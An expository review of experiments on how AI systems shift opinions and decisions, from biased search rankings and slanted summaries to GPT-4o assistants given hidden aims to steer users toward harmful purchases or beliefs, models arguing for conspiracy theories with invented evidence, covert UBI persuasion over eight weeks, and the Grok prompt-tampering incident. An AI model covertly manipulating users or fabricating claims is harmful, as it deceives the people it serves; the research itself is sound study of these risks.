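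In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described the search engine manipulation effect, in which the order of search results shifts the opinions of undecided people. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports three later experiments with 1,137 people who had said they held no strong beliefs about the topic. One experiment was about whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Participants read a short case for each side, gave their opinions, and then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone got the same 30 real web pages, but in different orders. The pages most favourable to AI came first for one group, the most critical came first for another, and the two kinds alternated for a control group.

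The researchers summarise the result as a "manipulation power" of 25.0%. Among the 246 people who saw a biased order, the number choosing the favoured side rose from 124 to 155. The rise is 25% of the original 124, but only about 13% of everyone who saw a biased order. The manipulation power for the other two topics was 30.9% and 17.8%.

The researchers asked participants only whether anything in the experiment had bothered them, and let them explain. They did not ask about bias directly because that would have inflated the number who reported noticing it. In the AI experiment, 38.2% of the people who saw a biased order noticed it. This is high for such an open question, perhaps because the bias was fairly conspicuous, with the top results all leaning one way and the opposing results last. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* showed participants similarly biased content on a search engine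 and two other platforms, and only 20 people, or 5.48% of those who saw biased content, showed any awareness of it.

Epstein and Li report that in an experiment with more than 2,000 people, part of the 2015 research, the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted even further toward the favoured candidate, on average, than those who didn't. They suggest that people may trust computer output too much. Someone who sees that most of the top results favour one candidate might also conclude that this candidate is better.

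Noticing the bias did not necessarily make people easier to persuade. They weren't randomly assigned to notice it, and those who did may have read more of the search results, giving them more chances both to spot the bias and to absorb it. The failed warnings in the autocomplete experiment are stronger evidence because the researchers decided who received them. But a warning can fail because people never connect it to what they are reading, as may have happened with the sponsorship labels in the e-book experiment. The search findings suggest that even people who make the connection can be persuaded.

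A search engine at least shows its users several sources. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an experiment in which participants saw biased search results, some with a box giving a direct answer. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, people with the box opened about a fifth fewer results, so they had less to check the answer against.

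### Slant that nobody requested

In all these experiments, the researchers created the slant on purpose. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI summary also changes readers' opinions when nobody has asked the AI to take a side.

The researchers had 1,912 people in the United States read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries that the researchers had deliberately given a liberal or a conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers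 scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. This small effect is also the least certain of the three. It was statistically significant across the whole sample, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. The liberal framing moved all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

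Using Wikipedia as the baseline also makes it unclear which text was slanted. A gap of a tenth of a point could mean that GPT-4o leaned liberal or that Wikipedia leaned conservative. Shu and colleagues have some evidence that GPT-4o leaned liberal. They found that its default summaries tended to have a liberal framing across a wide range of similar events, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

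They also chose events that few people know about. Karell says in Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that they would probably have found no effect with a famous event such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, because many people already have firm views on it. This limits how far the result applies, although people are most likely to ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know well. Karell calls the effects modest but says in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) that they could add up for someone who often uses chatbots to look up facts.

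The results cover readers' opinions but not whether anyone noticed the framing. Even a suspicious reader would have had little evidence of slant, because each person saw only one version of each event and the facts were accurate.

### Reviews that change tone

Summaries can also affect what people buy. Alessa, Somane and colleagues had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across the models, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

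The researchers then recruited 70 people to read reviews of products such as headsets and radios, either in the original or as AI summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, although the paper and the university both describe it as people being 32% more likely to buy.

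The experiment measured buying decisions and the price people would pay, which was 4.5% higher after they read a summary. It did not measure whether people noticed what the summary had changed. Someone who read only the summary couldn't see the change, just as someone who read only the hotel answer couldn't see that it left out the Birch's lower price.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of examples. In a reply to a peer reviewer, Alessa and colleagues explain that they used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. No group read AI summaries that had kept the original tone, or summaries written by people, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the change in tone and how much from reading a short, tidy text. The tone very likely mattered, but the result applies to summaries that are badly wrong rather than to AI summaries in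 general.

The reported statistics also make the size of the gap look more certain than it is. The chi-squared value of 78 implies about 690 buying decisions, or roughly ten per person. A standard chi-squared test treats these as independent, but one person's decisions are likely to resemble each other. The gap is still large enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

One reviewer objected that a summary always involves choices about emphasis, and that without human summaries nobody can tell whether the models did worse than a person would. The researchers replied that a summary of a product review should keep the customer's judgement, which seems right for reviews. Their claim that all parts of an interview are equally valid is harder to defend. The editor pointed out that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising interviews.

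Some of the tone changes may be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 test reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would seem to change tone even if none did. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), three of the four models changed the tone of a similar share of Amazon reviews, 14.5% to 16%. However, a summary of an ambiguous review will often be ambiguous in the same way, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent and some of the changes are probably real.

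In the same version, only about 4% of the Amazon summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised buying by 32 percentage points and the other summaries had no effect, buying would rise by about 1.3 points overall. But the models more often turned positive reviews neutral. Three did so in 6% to 7% of summaries, and the fourth, a small Microsoft model called Phi-3, did so in 21%. If a neutral summary makes people less likely to buy, these models may have discouraged more purchases than they encouraged.

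## Chatbot advice with a hidden aim

A chatbot that gives advice can respond to its reader's doubts, which a summary or a suggested sentence cannot do, and people often ask for advice on matters they find hard to judge. Researchers have studied what happens when the advice serves someone else's purpose by giving models secret goals and letting people consult them about purchases, personal problems and contested beliefs.

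### Purchases and personal problems

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss three decisions with an assistant built on GPT-4o. Half made financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop for an imaginary user with a limited budget. One of the four options suited this user best. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an overpriced one with unneeded features, and one with a low initial price but a continuing subscription. The other participants dealt with emotional problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. For these, the best option was to tackle the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

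Participants rated every option, talked to one of three randomly assigned assistants for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The researchers instructed the neutral assistant to be unbiased and helpful. The second had a hidden aim, which was to earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

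In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of decisions and the last two are shares of people.

| Decisions and assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Found the assistant helpful | Mentioned an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
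| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the table, but only the table's figures fit the full results, in which the possible outcomes add up to 100%.

Moves to a harmful option include moves from one harmful option to another, which is partly why the neutral assistant's figures are so far above zero. Counting how often people ended up favouring the best option gives a clearer comparison. In financial decisions, this happened in about 48% of cases with the neutral assistant and about 15% with either manipulative one. In emotional decisions, it happened in about 66% of cases with the neutral assistant and 37% to 40% with the manipulative ones.

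The researchers' main tests treat each person's three decisions as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. But the effect of the hidden aim on financial decisions was large enough (z = 5.09) that it would still be significant if each person had made the same kind of move all three times (z = 2.94).

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, an assistant with a hidden aim had about the same influence on financial and emotional decisions. Compared with a neutral assistant, it raised the rate of harmful moves by 33 percentage points in financial decisions and just under 30 in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were easier to manipulate in financial decisions, perhaps because they expect AI to be objective about prices and features, but people also made harmful moves more often in those decisions when the assistant was neutral.

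The researchers asked people open questions about the assistant and coded the replies for any mention of an ulterior motive. Of the 154 people whose assistant had a hidden aim, 23 (15%) voiced this suspicion, compared with 1 of the 79 (1%) whose assistant was neutral. The false-alarm rate was far higher in the e-book experiment, where 10.7% of people with the neutral assistant said yes to a direct question about bias. People asked open questions seem to report fewer suspicions but better-founded ones. Some of the other 131 people may have had doubts that they didn't write down.

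Sabour and colleagues also take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. But someone can find an assistant helpful and still suspect it of favouring an option. Also, in financial decisions, significantly fewer people found the assistant helpful when it had the list of tactics than when it was neutral.

The list of tactics did not make the assistant better at steering people. The researchers conclude that a hidden aim is enough, which slightly overstates the result because they also told both manipulative assistants to consider each person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. Still, the result suggests that a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation to steer its customers. The assistant with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics. It tried to create good feelings about the harmful option in 30% of its financial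 replies and 46% of its emotional ones, and used guilt in only 2% and 5%.

As in the e-book experiment, participants had little at stake. But they had read descriptions of all the options before the conversation, so they could have compared the assistant's advice with the user's stated needs.

### Everyday questions

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, used questions closer to the ones people ask chatbots. Their 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain each picked a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim: to make the user dependent on AI, to put productivity before wellbeing, to obtain personal data, to sell something or to promote a view. Each aim had a harmful version and a well-meaning one.

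The researchers designed these assistants around a taxonomy they call PUPPET. An influence counts as more manipulative in this taxonomy the more it is hidden, exploits a person's weaknesses or targets them individually. Whether the influence is wrong is a separate question, as with the insurer's exercise assistant described earlier.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed a statement related to the hidden aim. For the investment question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Ratings changed by almost 16 points on average, but this figure ignores direction, so it includes people who moved away from the assistant's aim or just placed the slider slightly differently the second time. The median change was close to zero.

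A better sign of influence is that people's odds of moving toward the harmful belief doubled when the chatbot had a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues describe these people as twice as likely to move, but doubling the odds less than doubles the probability. If 30% of people would have moved anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%.

Smith and colleagues, who adapted their own assistant from this one, note that the harmful aims produced the largest belief shifts in the study.

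Software might spot manipulation that readers miss, so Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge every conversation using several published methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs had changed. The strongest correlation was only 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that the number of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict how much people are swayed.

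The test was harsh, though, because the researchers again ignored the direction of the change, and because a detector can correctly flag a manipulative conversation that didn't change anyone's mind. GPT-4o did better when they asked it to predict each person's new rating from the conversation and the old rating. Its predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.46.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

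The assistants in these studies hid their aim, but a chatbot can also argue openly for a position and hide that it has been told it may lie. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then instructed a model either to promote the theory or to argue against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

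In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

People also tended to think better of the model that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated it higher for telling them something new (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and found it more collaborative. Of its claims, 26.5% were false, compared with 11.8% for the model that argued against the theory. Ratings followed the same pattern in the second experiment. But across all four experiments combined, counting only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, people rated the model that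 argued against the theory slightly higher overall. The preference for the misleading model may therefore not extend beyond GPT-4o.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading model seemed more collaborative because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so promoting a theory affirmed their judgement while arguing against it challenged them.

Participants rated both models as about equally biased. They may have been right, since each model argued for only one side. But they apparently did not notice that the models differed in truthfulness.

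The persuasion was reversible. In the first experiment, some people had talked to a model that promoted a theory. Afterward, the researchers told them that the model had misled them, and used another copy of it to rebut its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims each person had heard. Users of a real chatbot would get such a correction only if somebody noticed that they had been misled.

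In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, even though 89% of Gemini's claims supporting the theories were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. They wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The three models that raised belief increased the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Conversations against the theories reduced that share by about 24 points. Some people may have found a theory more believable without trusting the evidence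 enough to repeat it.

### What makes people suspicious

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 to learn which features of a chatbot's answers they found manipulative. They showed each person 11 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair contained a manipulative feature.

Almost everyone objected when a chatbot turned a children's role play sexual (recognised by 31 people), recommended products nobody had asked for (31) or posed as a licensed counsellor (29). Participants were also suspicious of political one-sidedness, invented references and sudden personal questions. In most of these cases the chatbot had broken a social rule or shown an obvious agenda.

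Only 17 people recognised excessive flattery, and 19 recognised unnecessary length and follow-up questions. Those who missed them often took the flattery for politeness and the length for thoroughness. In one pair of answers, a user told the chatbot they had stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot congratulated them. One participant found this "heart-warming" until they compared it with the more careful answer. Other people considered only whether the chatbot had answered the question, or assumed it knew better than they did.

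People would probably notice less in ordinary use than they did in the interviews, because participants saw a fair answer beside each manipulative one and the researchers asked directly about manipulation. In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who could flag messages during a task flagged only 4.0% of the flattering ones. The published results also include no false-alarm rate.

The high rate for product recommendations comes from interviews in which the chatbot answered a question about which colour of light helps with sleep by listing lamps and prices. The rate was lower in the e-book experiment, where 22.3% of people reported bias in the persuading assistant. People expect recommendations in a bookshop, so a slanted one doesn't stand out.

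Participants still preferred the manipulative answer in 18% of the cases in which they had recognised the manipulation. One participant knew that a chatbot's estimate of their IQ was inflated but liked getting a definite number.

Even specialists find it hard to say which part of a reply is manipulative. Two of the researchers in the Smith study independently labelled the tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM's labels hardly matched theirs. Smith and colleagues therefore had to rely on the assistant's own plan for each reply when annotating manipulative replies for users in real time.

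An assistant's hidden aim may be easier to judge than its tactics. In the study by Shen and colleagues, agreement between two trained annotators, on a similar scale, was 0.80 when they rated how strongly an assistant pursued its hidden aim, but only 0.47 when they named the tactic in a particular reply. However, they rated the aim in just 17 conversations and presumably knew which aim to look for, whereas an ordinary user would have to guess it.

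### Trust in the adviser

Some of the people in the interviews trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that merely believing an adviser is an AI can make people more willing to follow it. Participants judged whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, saw another answer and could then change their own. The researchers told some of them truthfully where the other answer came from and misled the rest.

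| Source of the other answer | What people were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% |
| Human | AI | 31.8% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% |
| Human | Human | 11.3% |

The label mattered far more than the real source. The AI was a simple image classifier that gave no arguments, so the experiment separates the effect of trust from that of persuasive writing. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, whether the model misled or corrected them, while frequent AI users changed theirs less.

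### More facts than a reader can check

A careful reader could check a chatbot's claims, but not as fast as the chatbot makes them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain. They compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

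When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations in the study averaged nine minutes, so this is almost three claims a minute. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether the amount of text AI writes explains why it is so persuasive. AI models were more persuasive than every group of people tested, including elite competitive debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

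The researchers then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and told it to write replies of similar length. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This shows that speed and length matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the AI wrote less of everything. Comparing all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders gives stronger evidence about claims. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

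People did not seem to detect the false claims. When a larger share of a persuader's claims was inaccurate, people were hardly any more inclined to suspect the persuader of lying or inventing things (the correlation was only 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as closely to false claims as to accurate ones.

It is unclear why adding claims makes an answer more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only in this last case would the number itself mislead them, but in all three, false claims could mislead a reader who can't check them.

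When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Checking every claim wouldn't always protect a reader either. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell to 5.9%. The effect on belief fell by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. The model could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context, as the slanted hotel answer did.

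### Underestimating a biased adviser

People can also notice that an adviser is unreliable and wrongly conclude that it hasn't affected them. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was accurate, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one made errors that were as large but went in both directions. People always gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

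Their own estimates still changed. People's average error shrank by 1.6 points with the accurate algorithm, and their estimates rose by 2.0 points with the biased one. The researchers used two methods to put these effects on a common scale, and both showed that they were equal in size. Yet people said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

One explanation is that people saw the biased algorithm's mistakes, gave its answers less weight and assumed this had protected them. They may also have understood "influence" as following the algorithm's answers rather than as a gradual change in their own. Estimating dots is very different from taking advice, and a drift of two points is small, but the drift could accumulate with repeated use. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm, their estimates became about one point more biased with each block of trials.

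## Hidden persuasion in weeks of ordinary use

Almost all of these experiments took place in one sitting, on a topic the researchers had chosen. People who use an assistant every day bring up their own topics, and over time they may learn to trust it or recognise its habits. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use.

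The researchers built their own assistant with web search, file uploads and voice, like commercial assistants. In the summer of 2026, they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking political claims, to get them used to the assistant. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

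The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other 1,738 people had an assistant without this instruction. At the end, 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

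The hidden instruction was to "gently guide the conversation" by adding a sentence or two about UBI, at most once per conversation and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. A second model checked whether each mention sounded forced. If a forced mention was in the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

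All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

In the table, each persuasive assistant is compared with a version that wasn't trying to persuade anyone. SD stands for standard deviations.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion of UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
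| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rated as "trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Rated as biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, about a tenth of the 0.49-point shift from one open conversation. The smaller shift was statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = 0.025), but its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Weekly surveys during that period showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up.

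The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have last read about UBI weeks before the final survey. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. It's therefore unclear how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted.

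### How often the argument reached people

Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and a set of suggested economic topics to everyone's assistant, and by the end of the study 60% of the group had come across UBI. It came up in about 3.4% of this group's conversations, or roughly two of the average user's 65.

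Some of those mentions hardly argued for anything. When assigned to oppose UBI, the model often described the policy's benefits before raising a doubt. A classifier identified an average of only 1.2 conversations per user in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and more than half of the group had none.

The average effect therefore includes many people whom the argument never reached. To estimate the effect on the rest, the researchers used the fact that the hidden instruction raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points among those who took the final survey. If the instruction affected nobody else, the whole average effect must have come from these people:

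$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067.$$

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136). This is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the rarity of the argument explains only part of the gap.

The hidden arguments were also short. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation with the hidden-persuasion assistant, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Since even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two, the experiment can't show what dozens of repetitions would do.

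The effect may also have faded quickly. Among people who had discussed a relevant subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. However, these people differed from the others in what they chose to talk about, and possibly in how open they were to the argument.

### What users noticed

In the final survey, participants rated how much they agreed that the assistant was trying to persuade them and that it "felt biased". The assistant with the hidden instruction scored 0.128 standard deviations higher than the ordinary one for trying to persuade and 0.120 higher for bias. Both differences are only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions (p = 0.049), and the researchers treat them as exploratory because they added the questions to their plan partway through the experiment.

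So some people detected something, but the averages don't show how many. The average persuasion ratings differed by 0.13 points on the five-point scale. That would happen if 13 people in a hundred each gave a rating one point higher than they otherwise would have, or if about three in a hundred went from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The ratings also don't show what people noticed, because participants weren't asked which view the assistant was promoting. Some may have spotted the recurring remarks about UBI, while others may just have found the assistant a little opinionated.

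Suppose someone sees one persuasion rating from a user of each assistant and guesses that the higher rating came from the user with the hidden persuader. If the ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, the guess would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the open conversation, the same method would be right about 86% of the time, but there the comparison group had just chatted about autumn, which makes the contrast about as sharp as it could be.

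The figure for hidden persuasion is low partly because it reached so few people. If only people who had encountered an argument could notice it, dividing by 0.51 as before gives a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations for them, which is still small.

Trust in the assistant did not fall, but people in the hidden-persuasion group were less willing to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend, both by 0.113 standard deviations. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but this is weak evidence of how they felt, because the researchers were paying them to have conversations. Perhaps the remarks about UBI mildly annoyed people without making them doubt the assistant's other answers.

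### Whether strong persuasion can stay hidden

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both strongly and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. To have a larger effect, it would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and more users would notice and perhaps leave.

They also tested whether arguing harder would make the answers less appealing. They took 437 messages that had led the assistant to mention UBI and generated new replies with the open persuader's instruction. A reward model, an AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the original replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the new ones. No people rated these replies, so this is only indirect evidence of how users would react.

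The main results fit this conclusion. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion and raised the two suspicion ratings by about eleven and twelve times as much. Hiding the persuasion therefore reduced suspicion and effect by roughly the same proportion. Similarly, the concealing assistant in the e-book experiment aroused less suspicion but sold less. However, the hidden effect on UBI opinions is so uncertain that the true ratio between the effects could be very different.

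The experiment also tested only a very light dose and a very heavy one. A pilot study with the same assistant tested a dose in between. In July 2026, before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues gave all 4,423 enrolled users an assistant with one of two hidden instructions, which applied only when the user brought up social media. Under one, the model was to argue that social media is good for mental health and never reveal its lean. Under the other, it was to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with it.

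The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as far as the hidden persuasion about UBI. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, and nine weeks after the pilot it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Beliefs recovered at different speeds, and eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided assistant still agreed less, by about 0.1 standard deviations, that scientists consider social media harmful.

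The pilot has its own weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister it, and they compared the one-sided assistant with a balanced one, which brought up harms that some users might not have thought of. If the balanced assistant made people more worried about social media, that effect accounts for part of the difference. The results also cover only attitudes, so they don't show whether people noticed the slant.

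Still, the pilot suggests that hidden persuasion about UBI was weak largely because the assistant had to wait for a chance to bring it up and then keep its argument to a sentence or two. When people ask about the subject themselves, as they usually do when choosing a hotel or a fitness tracker, the assistant can devote the whole answer to it without seeming odd. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that strong persuasion can go mostly unnoticed when the user has asked for a recommendation. The conclusion of Velez and colleagues applies better to a company that wants to spread a political view among people who are talking about something else.

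Strong persuasion doesn't always reduce people's trust in an AI system. In experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people who had talked to a model promoting a theory reported more trust in AI than those who had talked to one arguing against it.

Several features of the UBI experiment may have made its effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the model to be persuasive. Participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. Each weekly survey also asked for their opinion of UBI, which may have made them more alert when the assistant mentioned it.

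Other features probably made the effect larger. Many Americans have no firm opinion of UBI, and Velez and colleagues would expect opinions to shift less on a more polarised issue. The payments and the suggested economic topics also gave the assistant more chances to bring up UBI than it would normally have. The experiment covered only UBI. A company that slanted answers on many subjects might have more total influence, but it would also leave more evidence for anyone auditing the answers.

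### The Grok incident

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it added remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless conspiracy theory, to answers on unrelated subjects. In *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, Nolan and Smith (2025) describe a user who asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered the question and then, in a new paragraph, began discussing attacks on white farmers.

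Users quickly spotted the pattern and shared examples, and the remarks stopped the same day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not say who made the change, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

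The incident shows that users can catch hidden instructions, but these were very easy to catch. The text itself was fairly guarded. In the HBO answer, Grok wrote that courts and experts blamed general crime and that it remained "skeptical of both narratives". Users noticed the paragraph because it had nothing to do with the question. If someone had asked Grok about farm attacks in South Africa that day, the same paragraph might have passed for an even-handed answer, although it treated a baseless theory as an open question. Grok's replies were also public, so people could see that strangers were getting the same strange remarks, whereas users of a private assistant see only their own conversations.

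Grok also attributed the remarks to its creators' instructions when Nolan and Smith asked it to explain them. xAI later confirmed that somebody had changed the prompt, but Platformer warns that chatbots can invent explanations like Grok's.

We can't reliably tell from known cases how often users catch hidden instructions, because the cases that nobody catches don't become known. In an earlier case, according to Platformer, X users discovered in February 2025 that a change to Grok's system prompt had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. Platformer expects later attempts to be subtler and more relevant to the user's question.

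### The dispute over laboratory results

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from AI persuasion because they guarantee that the persuasive conversation takes place. The London School of Economics (LSE) reports that the team behind the large British study of 19 models had already seen this problem with its own results, since long conversations full of information are the most persuasive but may be the hardest to bring about in real life.

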